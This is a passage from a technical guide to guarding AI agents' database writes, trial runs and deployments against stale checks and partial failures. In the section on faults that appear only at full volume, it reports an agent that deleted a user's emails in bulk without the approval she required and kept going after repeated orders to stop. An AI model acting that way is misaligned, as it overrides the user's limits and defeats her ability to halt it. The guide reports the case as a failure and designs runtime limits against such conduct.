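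The other two remedies use a transaction with several statements. In a serializable transaction, the tool reads the record, tests it and writes the change. PostgreSQL guarantees a result that the transactions could have produced by running one after another. If it can't, it cancels a transaction, and the tool has to start again from the first read. If a condition spans several records, the other writers must use serializable transactions too.

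With a row lock, the tool reads the record using `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE`, which makes other transactions wait to change that row until the tool's transaction ends. The tool can then test the record and write to it without another change in between. In both cases, as in a trial transaction, the model should finish its reasoning before the transaction begins.

### What each guard let through

Zheng and colleagues compared these guards in a benchmark called ShiftGuard. Its sixteen operations include restarting a failed job, granting a role, rotating a storage key and promoting a snapshot. For each operation, they prepared some changes that made the action unsafe and others that left it safe. They ran the operations on PostgreSQL, each time making one of these changes between the check and the action. They then used a separate program to determine from the database whether the action had been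 safe.

| Guard | Unsafe writes, of all trials | Harmless changes that led to a block | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Separate preflight check | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Global change counter | 0% | 100% | 0.13 ms |
| Version check | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Condition inside the write | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |
| Row lock | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |

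Running a separate check stopped none of the harmful changes, which occurred in 45.5% of the trials, so it was no safer than running no check. This follows from the design, since each change arrived after the check had passed. The result shows that a separate check can't guarantee safety, but it doesn't measure how often such a check fails in practice.

The 80% figure also depends on the design. One-fifth of the harmless changes were in another table, and the version check allowed all of them. The rest changed the same row without affecting the action's safety, for example by updating an audit field, and the version check blocked them all. In a real database, the share of harmless changes blocked depends on how much unrelated information the row contains. A team can reduce that share by moving fields such as "last viewed" to another table.

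All these guards are fast enough for almost any agent. The version check looks fastest partly because it blocked so many writes, and a write that changes nothing finishes sooner. A blocked action took about 0.13 milliseconds and a successful one about 0.24 milliseconds when the condition was inside the write. The serializable transaction was the slowest, with an average of 0.82 retries per action.

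The row lock let more actions finish safely than any other guard (89.8% of trials, compared with 74.4% for the condition inside the write) by making the other process wait. In the example, the database promotes the snapshot while it is still valid, and the validation job marks it as failed a moment later. The promotion was safe when it happened, but a damaged snapshot is now in use. To keep the invariant that every snapshot in use is valid, the validation job must also check whether the snapshot it is failing has been promoted.

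The rate of unsafe writes was between these results when a separate authorization service held the permissions. The tool asked that service whether the action was allowed, then checked the other conditions as part of the database write. In 9.1% of trials, someone withdrew permission between the answer and the write, and the unsafe write went through.

### How much a shorter gap helps

Zheng and colleagues also tested the guards with changes that arrived independently of the agents' actions. In every configuration, four agents made 100 attempts each, pausing for 0.05 or 0.3 seconds between reading and acting, while up to sixteen other processes each made 20 changes a second. Without a guard, as many as 66.0% of the attempts were unsafe. With a separate check immediately before the write, at most 0.2% were unsafe in any configuration, or one attempt in 400. The check came after the pause, so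 the gap between the check and the write was well under a millisecond.

In these runs, version checks also blocked many attempts unnecessarily when the system was busy and most changes were harmless. With sixteen processes and the longer pause, a version check unnecessarily blocked 4.8% of all attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were. At 70%, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts with the condition inside the write, 33.5% with the version check and 3.5% with the global counter.

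The risk from a gap is easy to estimate if harmful changes arrive at random. If a fact becomes false λ times per second on average, the chance that this happens during a gap of *g* seconds is:

1 − *e*^(−λ*g*)

If a harmful change happens about once an hour, the chance of one occurring between the check and the action is about one in 12 million for a gap of 0.3 milliseconds, about one in 1,800 for two seconds of reasoning, and 86% for a two-hour wait for approval, so the runtime has to rerun its checks after an approval.

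But the formula can be badly wrong because changes often happen close together. Two workers may respond to the same customer complaint and issue the same refund within a second of each other. A busy system also lengthens the gap between check and action when other processes are writing most. In the DynamoDB outage, the Enactor fell behind because other Enactors kept taking the lock, and the newer plans they were applying made its own plan stale.

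*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) tried to reduce the problem in agents that had no conditional writes. Its benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, uses 66 everyday tasks from AgentDojo. Lilienthal and Hong judged by hand that 56 of these contained a gap between check and action that could matter. For example, an agent might read a calendar and later add a meeting, assuming the time was still free. They tested three remedies with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

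The first rewrote the user's request to discourage plans with a gap, which reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The second watched for risky pairs of tool calls, which GPT-4o had identified from the tools' descriptions. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those the agent planned. The third combined a risky pair of tools into one, so the model did no reasoning between the two calls.

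Together, the three remedies reduced the share of runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%, and the average gap from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. With 66 tasks, the drop from 12% to 8% is about three runs, which could easily be chance. The 12% is surprisingly low, given that 55 of the 66 original plans were vulnerable. It may count only the runs that the automatic detector flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight, and eight is 12% of 66.

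Combining the tools is the most useful of the three remedies because it removes the slowest part of the gap. Lilienthal and Hong describe the combined tool as atomic, meaning that nothing can happen between its steps. This is true only if the system it acts on also treats those steps as a single operation. Otherwise, another process can still make a change during the remaining 0.08 seconds, just as it can after a separate preflight check.

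### The runtime should hold the version number

A version check compares the record's current version with the one the agent read, so the earlier version number has to be stored somewhere. In the easiest design, the model receives the number with the rest of the record and includes it in its request. In ShiftGuard, this design allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of 3,456 decisions that Zheng and colleagues had recorded from three small open models. When the runtime stored the number instead, the same decisions led to no unsafe writes.

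The version number the model writes is dangerous when it differs from the version the agent read but matches the current one. In the snapshot example, the agent read version 11 and the validation job then raised the version to 12. If the model writes 12 in its request, the check passes and the database promotes the failed snapshot.

All of the unsafe writes in this test came from Phi-4-mini, in 14.7% of its decisions. Gemma4-8B and Qwen3-4B had none. In a newer set of proposals, the rate was 31.7% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, 1.1% for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and 0.1% for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Today's leading models are much larger and would probably copy a number correctly even more often, but keeping the number in the runtime is so easy that there is little reason to rely on them. The table's comparison of guards doesn't depend on any model, because Zheng and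 colleagues used scripted requests for it.

The runtime should save the record's version number when it gives the record to the model, then attach that number to the model's later write. It must not fetch a new version number just before writing. The new number would already reflect any changes made since the agent read the record, so the check would miss them.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

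A condition inside the write protects only the facts it includes. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this with five hazards that their conditions didn't cover:

- Another process promoted a newer snapshot of the same dataset.
- The approval for granting a role expired.
- A job started using an artifact that the agent was about to delete, as in the deletion described earlier.
- Other jobs used up the quota that the agent needed to scale a job.
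- Someone else began replacing a credential that the agent was about to replace.

The condition inside the write missed all five changes in all 20 trials of each. The global counter and the version check caught three of them, because those changes altered the record the agent was writing to. The other two, the new reference and the used-up quota, were in other tables, and all three guards missed them.

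A version check can therefore catch harmful changes that nobody thought to list, but it also blocks the action after harmless ones. It suits rare and serious actions, where the agent can read the record again and reconsider. For frequent actions on records that change often, it is better to check only the facts the action depends on, provided someone has worked out what they are.

A version check can miss an expired approval. In the experiment, another process recorded the expiry in the row, which changed the row's version. In many real systems, an approval expires without any write to the row, so the version stays the same. The write should compare the expiry time with the database's own clock, for example with `approval_expires_at > now()`.

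A guard can also include the right condition but check it against the wrong data. When Zheng and colleagues had the guard read permissions from an out-of-date cache, it missed every withdrawal of permission in the test, just as it did when they removed the permission condition. When the guard checked a different record of the same kind, it missed every withdrawal and also 81.2% of the cases in which the agent had acted on stale data.

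### Conditions that span several records

Adding the missing condition is not always enough. For the artifact, the obvious repair is a clause that allows the deletion only if the reference table contains no reference to the artifact. This stopped the deletion in all 100 trials where another job had already finished adding a reference, but failed in all 100 trials where the deletion and the addition overlapped.

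In those trials, the other job locked the artifact's row and added its reference. The deletion started and waited for the lock. When the job finished, the deletion continued, but it searched the reference table as it had been when the deletion statement started. The new reference was not yet visible then, so the condition passed.

The successful repair takes the lock in one statement and tests the condition in the next:

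```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT 1 FROM artifacts WHERE id = 'a-17' FOR UPDATE;

UPDATE artifacts SET deleted = true
WHERE id = 'a-17'
  AND NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM artifact_references
                  WHERE artifact_id = 'a-17');
COMMIT;
```

Under PostgreSQL's default settings, each statement can read everything that other transactions had committed before it started. The second statement starts only after the tool has the lock, so it can read the new reference. This version made no unsafe deletions in any trial. In a separate setup where every commit had to reach the disk, it took a median of 2.31 milliseconds, compared with 2.10 for the original condition.

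The lock works only if every program that adds a reference first takes the lock and then checks that the artifact hasn't been deleted. A single script that skips either step brings the hazard back. A foreign key would not help, because the deletion only sets a field and leaves the artifact's row in the table.

Coding agents can have the same problem without a database. Mraz and colleagues describe one agent that finds no uses of a piece of code and removes its definition, while another agent sees the definition and adds a use. They edit different files, so the version-control system merges their work without a conflict and the program breaks. A version check on the edited files passes for both agents. To catch the error, the runtime has to record everything each agent read, including search results, and check it all again before merging.

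In one of their coding tasks, running agents in parallel took about 40% less time than running them one after another, but the agents overwrote or broke each other's work. After a planner received the failed run and identified the missed dependencies, the agents succeeded in parallel and were still 1.23 times as fast as in sequence. This speedup is smaller, but it shows that agents can avoid these errors without working one at a time.

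### Facts and actions in different systems

A database can't test facts that are stored somewhere else. In one test, Lyu and colleagues had an agent prepare a refund, then changed the refund policy, which was separate from the order. A version check on the order alone let the refund through in all 100 trials, because the order had not changed. Checking the policy's version as well, as part of the write, stopped all 100 refunds. The test repeated one scripted sequence, so it shows the mechanism but not how often such changes occur.

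Lyu and colleagues' system, ATR, records the conditions that justify each pending action and retests the affected ones when something changes. It gave the right answer in all 210,000 runs of its main test, though these repeated only 15 different cases with rules the developers had written. ATR needs a complete list of dependencies. When the researchers randomly removed the one dependency that mattered from 10% of unsafe cases, ATR let through 9.97% of all unsafe cases.

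The simplest solution is to keep a copy of the deciding fact in the database that makes the change, and have the policy's owner update the original and the copy in one transaction. If that isn't possible, the runtime can use a lease, which is a promise that the fact won't change before a stated time. A lease should come with a fencing token, a number that increases with each new lease. The system that makes the change rejects any request whose number is lower than the highest it has received. Otherwise, a worker that stalls for longer than its lease can resume and act on the expired lease, as the delayed Enactor did after its check.

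### When an outside service has no conditional write

Many services support conditional writes under another name. A web service may return a version label called an ETag with each record and accept an update only if the label still matches. If a service has nothing like this, the runtime itself can often protect the most important fact it checked.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that books a trip with a budget of €1,500. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Each costs less than the budget and both bookings succeed, but together they cost €1,600. The agent cancels the hotel but still has to pay for the flight, which isn't refundable.

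The airline and the hotel have no access to the budget, but the company's own database can store it. Before each booking, the runtime reserves the money with a conditional write:

```sql
UPDATE budgets SET remaining = remaining - 900
WHERE trip = 't-7' AND remaining >= 900;
```

If the flight's reservation succeeds, €600 remains and the hotel's reservation changes no rows. The runtime should make both reservations before booking anything, so that it doesn't buy a flight for a trip with no hotel.

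The runtime must keep the €900 reserved until the outcome of the booking is confirmed. If the connection fails before the airline replies, the runtime can't determine whether the agent has a ticket. Releasing the money could lead to overspending, and repeating the request could buy a second ticket. *From Evidence to Effect* (2026) recommends keeping the reservation and trying again only after confirming that the first attempt had no effect. Its design also requires the receiving service to recognise repeated requests and check that the agent still has authority, which many services can't do.

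Retries need the kind of stable identifier described earlier for payments. Some services accept one, called an idempotency key, and carry out a repeated request only once. If a service doesn't accept one, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking whether the first request succeeded before trying again, but this leaves a small gap in which duplicates can still occur. An idempotency key doesn't keep any other fact true. For example, it prevents a second refund from the same request, but it doesn't prevent a refund that a new policy forbids.

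A temporary hold is better when the service offers one, and it works like the tentative writes described earlier. A refundable hold on a seat keeps the seat available, and perhaps its price fixed, while the runtime checks that the rest of the trip is possible. The runtime in *Atomix* (2026), which handles holiday bookings and similar tasks, also holds back the confirmation email until the bookings can become final, much as Cordon queues its messages.

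The runtime usually can't tell from a tool's description which of these methods will work. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools that used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Many of the tools use the standard's labels for properties such as whether an action is destructive or safe to repeat. But the labels are only rough hints, and they can't fully express any of the capabilities that Trofimov and Novikov consider necessary, such as finding out whether an uncertain action took effect. A team therefore has to read each service's documentation, test the service's behavior, and record the result in the runtime.

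If all the writers belong to the same company, they can send their requests through one program that checks and carries them out one at a time. This has the same effect as a lock, as long as nobody uses the service directly. Otherwise, the runtime can only read the facts just before sending the request and again afterwards. This is often good enough for a reversible action, because the second reading shows whether to undo it. Lyu and colleagues recommend blocking an irreversible action that depends on permission or safety if the receiving system can't confirm that the deciding facts are still true.

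## Trying the action on a small scale first

Sometimes the only way to learn whether a write works is to make one. An outside service may accept a request but drop one of its fields, or a backup tool may save its files to the wrong disk. The runtime can limit the damage by starting small. It can make a canary write, which means sending one marked, artificial record along the real path, reading it back by a different route and removing it. Or it can apply the change to a small first batch of real items and then pause.

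Suppose an agent has to convert the amounts on 40,000 invoices held by an outside accounting service. The service used to store amounts in cents and now requires whole currency units, so the agent plans to divide every amount by 100. But 400 of the invoices are in yen, which has no smaller unit, so dividing would make those amounts 100 times too small.

### Canary writes

For the invoices, the runtime would take these steps:

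1. Create a marker that occurs nowhere else, such as `canary-7f3a91`, and log it before writing anything. If the runtime crashes halfway, the log shows what to clean up.
2. Create an invoice for a test customer with the marker in its reference field, and convert its amount with the same credentials, address and program as the real job.
3. Wait up to a fixed time for the result to appear by a different route, such as the service's export file, and compare every field with the expected value.
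4. Delete the invoice and confirm by the same route that it has gone.
5. Stop the job if the write fails, the invoice doesn't appear in time, a field differs or the clean-up fails.

Reading a test write back by a different route matters because the program that made the write can often read it when nobody else can. Elasticsearch is a search database that runs on a group of machines. When someone registers a backup location, Elasticsearch by default tests it from all the machines that manage the group or hold data, according to Elastic's *Verify snapshot repository API*. One machine writes a small file and the others try to read it. If each machine has a separate disk under the same folder name, the writer can read the file but the others can't.

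pgBackRest, a backup tool for PostgreSQL, has a `check` command that tests whether the database's log of changes reaches the backup storage. The command puts a named marker in the log, makes PostgreSQL send off the current piece, and by default waits up to a minute for it to arrive. In *pgbackrest check info fails without success*, a user reports that the setup command succeeded but this check failed every time, because the piece had not arrived within 60 seconds. On a standby server, the command can't make PostgreSQL send off a piece of log, so it tests only the storage settings.

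Banks have rules for canary writes that move money. In the United States, a company can test a customer's account by sending less than a dollar through ACH, the network for ordinary bank transfers. Nacha's *Micro-Entries* (2022) requires the description "ACCTVERIFY" and a sender's name that the customer will recognise. The company may take the money back, but it must send the deposit and withdrawal at the same time and can't withdraw more than it deposited. Eastern Bank adds that the account holder must complete the test, usually by reporting the amounts received. That report serves as the independent read, because the customer gets the amounts from their own bank.

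ACH also has a zero-dollar test, which gives weaker evidence because no reply counts as success. Hillcrest Bank's *2026 ACH Basics Reference Guide* allows the first real payment on the third banking day after the test settles if no return or correction has arrived. Nicolet Bank says that the receiving bank must verify the routing and account numbers but not the payee's name. A test sent to a stranger's valid account can therefore pass.

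A successful canary write shows that the credentials work, the address leads to the right service, the service accepts the format, and the record arrives where others can read it. It can't show that the agent has selected the right 40,000 invoices, because the runtime invented the test record. It also can't show how the service handles 40,000 changes in a row, or what happens to rare kinds of record. For example, a canary invoice in dollars would pass even though the yen amounts would come out wrong.

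A canary also tests only the address it was sent to. In December 2025, a cryptocurrency trader sent a test payment of almost $50 to the intended address, then sent almost $50 million to a different one. Protos' *Crypto trader loses $50M USDT to address poisoning scam* explains that a scammer had placed a look-alike address, with the same first and last characters, in the trader's transaction history. A runtime can prevent this by storing the tested address and using it for the real payment, so that neither a person nor a model copies it again.

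### Small first batches

A small first batch uses the agent's own selection of real items, so it can reveal mistakes that a canary write can't:

1. Finish the program and the full list of targets, then draw the batch at random from that list.
2. Save the old values of the items in the batch.
3. Apply the real change to the batch, using the program that will process the rest.
4. Pause for long enough that later jobs have read the changed items.
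5. Check each item against a source that the change didn't touch. For the invoices, this could be the bank's record of what each customer paid.
6. If any item is wrong, restore the old values and stop. Otherwise, release a larger batch.

A successful batch needs no clean-up beyond eventually deleting the saved values, since the team wanted the changes anyway.

The size of the batch determines which faults it is likely to reveal. If a fault affects a share *q* of the items, one random item escapes it with probability 1 − *q*, and all *n* items in a random batch escape it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance that the batch contains at least one faulty item is therefore:

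1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Share of items affected | Chance that 100 items reveal the fault | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 29,956 |

The yen invoices are 1% of the total, so a batch of 100 would contain none of them more than a third of the time. The formula assumes that the check detects every faulty item in the batch. If it detects only half of them, only 0.5% of invoices would expose the fault, and the chance that a batch of 299 reveals it falls from 95% to 78%.

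After a batch of *n* trials with no failures, the team can estimate how common a fault might still be. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than that, a batch of this size would have no failures less than 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this calculation, called the rule of three, to surgeons who had not yet had a particular complication. It works well for more than about 30 trials.

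For 300 clean invoices, the rule gives a failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. But a 1% rate could still mean 397 wrong amounts in the remaining 39,700 invoices, so it makes sense to increase the batch size in stages. After 3,000 clean invoices, the upper limit falls to about 0.1%, or 37 of the remaining 37,000.

The limit is much looser for any one kind of record. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If 40 of the 300 invoices belong to business customers, the limit for those invoices is 3/40, or 7.5%. A team that knows about a rare kind of record should add some to the sample but leave them out of the calculation for the whole list.

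### Batches that are not random

Suppose the company began selling in Japan in 2024 and the agent tries its change on the 300 oldest invoices. None of them is in yen, so the chance of finding the fault is zero instead of 95%. A larger batch doesn't help until it includes invoices from 2024. The rule of three still gives a limit of 1%, but only for invoices like the old ones. This mistake is easy to make because a database query that ends in `LIMIT 300` often returns the oldest rows. Adding `ORDER BY random()` before the limit fixes it in PostgreSQL, though this can be slow on a very large table.

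In April 2022, Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, accidentally deleted customers' sites after a small first run had succeeded (Atlassian, 2022). No AI agent was involved. Engineers were using a script to remove an outdated app from customers' sites, and it worked correctly on the first 30. For the next run, the engineers received the identifiers of entire sites instead of the identifiers of the app on each site. The deletion service accepted both kinds, so the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes. Restoring them took up to 14 days, though no customer lost more than five minutes of data.

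Every deletion in the next run was wrong, even though 30 correct deletions had implied, by the rule of three, a failure rate below about 10%. The identifiers of those 30 sites came from an earlier, correct list, so the sites were not a sample of the 883. Running one deletion from the new list and then trying to open the site would have revealed the fault. The trial has to start again whenever the list or the program changes.

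A pause also needs an active check. Atlassian's monitoring didn't detect the problem, because the script used a standard deletion procedure. The first customer complaint arrived after eight minutes. If the script ran at a steady pace, it had deleted about 300 sites by then. The easiest protection would have been to look up whether each identifier belonged to an app or a site, which doesn't require a trial.

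### Faults that appear only at full volume

Even a random batch can't reveal a fault that depends on the size of the whole job. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents on a personal computer. It had worked for weeks in a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). In the real inbox, it began deleting emails in bulk without approval. Yue told it several times from her phone to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer.

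In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explains that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens the conversation to fit the model's text limit. The shortened version left out her instruction to wait. If this explanation is right, a test on a small selection of her emails would not have revealed the problem, however representative the selection was.

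The runtime should therefore enforce the pause itself. If it had allowed 20 deletions and then required approval for more, compaction would not have affected the limit, because the limit would have been stored outside the conversation. Increasing the batch size in stages also helps, since a fault that depends on volume may appear before the agent has processed everything.

### Harm that takes time to show

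*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking two questions about any study that found no harm. The first is how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and the second is how many patients they studied and for how long. The second question also matters for software, where a batch can look clean simply because the pause after it was too short for problems to appear.

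Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that directs web traffic to customers' applications, applies a configuration change in a few locations first and continues only if errors and delays stay low (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, *Azure Front Door*, 2025). On October 29, 2025, a faulty change passed all these checks. The servers crashed during a clean-up task that ran after they had reported success. By then the change had spread worldwide, and the system had saved it as the "last known good" configuration, which it uses for automatic recovery.

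Microsoft added more stages and longer pauses, which increased the time to apply a change everywhere from 5–10 minutes to about 45 minutes. It also made the servers finish all their processing before reporting success, so that a fault of this kind appears within ten seconds. Running delayed work early, when possible, is usually better than waiting for it. If the accounting service sends statements at the end of each month, the runtime can generate draft statements for the 300 converted invoices immediately. The runtime should also keep the old amounts until the real statements have gone out, so that it still has them if an error is discovered late.

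### Harm from the trial itself

A canary write is a real write, and other programs may act on it. The test invoice could trigger an email, charge a card or count towards the month's revenue. The test customer should have the team's own email address and payment account, and the amount should be as small as the service allows. Reports can leave out records with the marker, but this filter should come as late as possible, because a canary that skips part of the normal processing doesn't test that part.

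A probe can also cause errors in the program that receives it. When someone turns on notifications in S3, Amazon's file storage service, S3 sends a test message. According to AWS's *Event notification types and destinations*, this confirms that the destination exists and that the sender has permission to publish there. But the test message is structured differently from a real notification, and AWS's *Event message structure* warns developers to handle both. A program that expects only real notifications may fail on the test message. Accepting the test message also doesn't show that a program can read real notifications.

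Test records also accumulate if the clean-up fails. A scheduled job can remove any more than an hour old, as long as it searches for the exact markers listed in the runtime's log. If it searched for the word "test", it could delete a real customer's record. The runtime should also limit how many canary writes an agent can trigger, since an agent that keeps retrying a failed task may create a new one each time. Nacha requires companies to monitor how many test payments they send and how many are returned.

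Any mistake in a first batch affects real people. A batch of 300 invoices would contain three yen invoices on average, and the customers who receive them could be billed the wrong amount. This risk is acceptable if the runtime can restore the amounts before anyone acts on them, but not if the action is an irreversible payment.

### Actions that have no small version

When an action can't be tried on a small part of its target, such as dropping a table or replacing a key that every program shares, an agent can often carry out a reversible version of the whole action first. Before dropping a table, for example, the runtime can rename it and wait. Programs that still use the old name will fail with an error, and changing the name back fixes them at once. The wait should be long enough for the least frequent regular job to run, which may be a quarterly report. In PostgreSQL, a rename doesn't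 expose dependent views (saved queries that other programs read like tables) because they keep working, but a plain `DROP TABLE` fails while a view depends on the table.

Atlassian's script also had a reversible mode. iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"* reports that the script could either mark sites for deletion, which allowed recovery, or delete them permanently, and that the engineers ran it in the wrong mode. By November 2022, Atlassian (2022) was preparing a control called "Site Delayed Deletion". A delay turns the whole deletion into a trial if the sites go offline immediately and the data is kept until customers have had time to complain.

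When replacing a key, the best substitute for a small-scale trial is a period when both the old and new keys work. The runtime adds the new key, moves one program to it, then moves the others. It then disables the old key and waits again before deleting it. If the service allows only one key at a time, the team can rehearse the replacement on a separate account and make sure beforehand that every program reads the key from the same place.

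When an action has no reversible version, the runtime can try it on a copy. The copy must contain production's real data. Atlassian had tested its script in staging, but the wrong identifiers didn't exist there, so the test couldn't reveal the mistake. A recently restored backup would have contained them. Microsoft uses a separate process on every Front Door server, called the Food Taster, which handles no customer traffic. It loads each new configuration first, and the processes that handle traffic receive the configuration only if it loads successfully. Tiwari and colleagues expected the Food Taster to be in use worldwide in January 2026. If it crashes, customers are unaffected, but it can't reveal a fault that only real requests trigger.

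## Testing a deployment before and after release

A deployment replaces a running program with a new version, or changes its settings or the machines it runs on. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that coding agents triggered more than half of the roughly six million daily deployments at the hosting company Vercel in June 2026, up from under 3% six months earlier. That count includes previews, which developers use to look at a change before releasing it.

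Caimito Agile Life's *Your Coding Agent Is Not a Deployment Pipeline* (2026) gives the example of a shop owner who asks a coding assistant to fix a small checkout problem. The assistant changes a few files on the server and reports success. The home page loads, but customers can't place an order. A runtime can catch failures like this by running the same steps for every deployment and stopping at the first step that fails. The times below are rough estimates.

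| Step | What it reads | Usual time | Fault it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | The proposed configuration and the current state of the system | Seconds to minutes | The change would delete something it should only update |
| Configuration check | Every setting, and the files and addresses it refers to | About a second | A wrong setting that nothing uses until an emergency |
| Smoke test in the target environment | Replies and stored records from a few test requests | Seconds to a minute | The new version starts but can't do its main job |
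| Release to a small share of traffic | Real customers' requests | Half an hour to two days | A fault that the test requests don't trigger |
| Comparison with the old version | Errors and response times of both versions | The same period | The new version works, but worse than the old one |
| Continue or return | The comparison, and limits set beforehand | Minutes to return, hours or days to reach everyone | A fault that appears only in some places |

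### Previewing the changes

Many teams describe their servers, databases and networks in text files, and use a program such as HashiCorp's Terraform to make the real system match. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the command reads the current state of existing objects, compares it with the files, and lists the changes needed without making any. The runtime can save that list, examine it and then apply it:

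```sh
terraform plan -out=tfplan     # work out the changes and save them
terraform show -json tfplan    # list them in a form a program can read
terraform apply tfplan         # carry out the saved list
```

For example, an agent that has to give a database more memory might also rename the database's entry in the Terraform files. By default, Terraform treats the renamed entry as a new database, so it plans to destroy the old one and create an empty one. The plan lists this deletion, which is easy to miss in the edit itself, and the runtime can block any plan that deletes an object holding data. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explains that applying a saved plan makes only the changes it lists, so later edits to the files can't add changes to it.

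The plan leaves some things out. In HashiCorp's sample output, a new object's identifier appears as "(known after apply)" because the object doesn't exist yet. The real system can also change after Terraform makes the plan, or the cloud provider may refuse a request for lack of capacity. The plan also can't show whether the software on the new servers will work.

The runtime should make the Terraform plan itself, because an agent could use `-refresh=false` to save time, which ignores changes made outside Terraform and can produce a wrong plan. The saved plan file contains passwords and other secrets in readable form, even if Terraform hides them on the screen, so the runtime should give the model only the list of changes.

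Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines, offers a preview called a server-side dry run. The server runs its usual checks on the request, fills in default values and returns the object it would have stored, but doesn't store it. This can reveal a missing permission, an invalid value or a request that exceeds a quota. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* points out that a dry run starts no programs and contacts no outside systems. A request to run version 2.41 of a program can therefore pass even if nobody has built that version.

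A dry run needs the same permission as the real change, so an agent that can do a dry run of a deployment can also carry it out by leaving out one option. This is another reason the runtime should hold the permission and do the dry run itself. The runtime should also turn on strict field checking. By default, the Kubernetes server drops any field it doesn't recognise and returns only a warning, so a misspelled memory limit could leave a program with no limit. The standard command-line tool turns on strict checking by default, but an agent that sends requests directly may not.

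Models often make mistakes that cheap checks can catch. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) attributes most factual errors in model-written Terraform files to arguments and resources that seem never to have existed.

In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), the quick command `terraform validate` rejected complex files written by Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, mainly because the files referred to resources they never declared.

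Passing these checks is still weak evidence that a deployment will succeed. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) had models write files for 153 tasks in CloudFormation, Amazon's equivalent of Terraform, and deployed the results in a test environment. Of the files with correct syntax, 42.7% failed to deploy. Claude 3.5, now an old model, succeeded on its first attempt in 30.2% of tasks, and in 98% when it could read the error messages and try up to 25 times. But even with this feedback, only 25.2% of the results matched what the user had asked for.

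### Settings that nothing uses until an emergency

A program can start and serve customers with a wrong setting if the code that uses the setting hasn't run yet. The founding study of early checks for such errors, *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016), examined 182 settings for backups, error handling and similar functions in six widely used programs. It found that errors in 37 of the settings could go unnoticed at startup.

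One of the programs was HDFS, which stores files across many machines. If its main server fails, a standby takes over, and the takeover can depend on a key file for logging in to other machines. HDFS did not read this file until a takeover began, so a wrong path in the settings would make the takeover fail and bring down the whole service.

An ordinary smoke test would store a file and read it back, and neither operation uses the key. To reach the faulty setting, the test would have to make the main server fail. At one large storage company, hidden errors like this made up 47.6% of customers' configuration problems but 75% of the most severe ones.

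Xu and colleagues built a tool, PCHECK, that finds the code that will later use a setting and runs a harmless imitation of it at startup:

1. The developers identify the functions that read settings, which took fewer than ten lines for five of the six programs.
2. PCHECK follows each setting through the source code and copies the instructions that use it, along with any other values they need.
3. It replaces instructions that would change something. For example, MySQL reopens its error log for writing, but the imitation only tests whether MySQL could write to that file.
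4. It runs the copied code at the end of startup, before the program accepts requests, and reports any setting that causes an error.

PCHECK detected 44 of 58 real errors (76%). The researchers had discovered 37 of the 58 themselves, and PCHECK caught 29 of these. The other 21, which had caused failures for real users, are a fairer test because the first 37 inspired the tool's design. PCHECK caught 15 of the 21 (71%).

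PCHECK found all 20 errors in the format or range of a value, 14 of 19 wrong file paths and 10 of the 19 remaining errors. It missed errors in some settings that a program passes to a shell command, because it can't determine whether running the command would be safe. It also has trouble with values whose meaning depends on the application, such as email addresses. The checks took between 0.6 and 780 milliseconds.

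When Xu and colleagues ran the checks on 830 configuration files from mailing lists and online forums, they found 282 errors and three false alarms. Two-thirds of the errors depended on the machine (for example, a path didn't exist there), and many of these settings had probably worked on their original machines. A setting that works in staging can likewise be wrong in production, so the check should run in the target environment, under the account the program will use.

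A team without such a tool can write a startup mode that reads every number, tests every file and contacts every address in the configuration. Each test should imitate real use as closely as possible. After a wrong path made the web proxy Squid hang for more than seven hours, its developers added a check that the path exists, but that check still passes if Squid isn't allowed to run the file.

### Five smoke tests for an order service

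A useful smoke test completes at least one task that customers need and uses the main systems that the new version depends on. Imagine a shop whose order service runs on twenty servers. The runtime installs the new version on one of them, keeps customers' requests away from it, and runs five tests:

| Test | What must be true | Fault it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the service for its version and environment | Both match the approved deployment | The old version is still running, or the new one has staging's settings |
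| Read an existing order with three items | Every field matches the database | The service uses the wrong database or misreads old orders |
| Place an order for a test customer | The order is in the database with the right total | The page loads but the service saves nothing |
| Send the same order again with the same identifier | The database still contains only one copy | A retry creates a duplicate |
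| Order minus one items | The service refuses and saves nothing | The new version has lost a validation rule |

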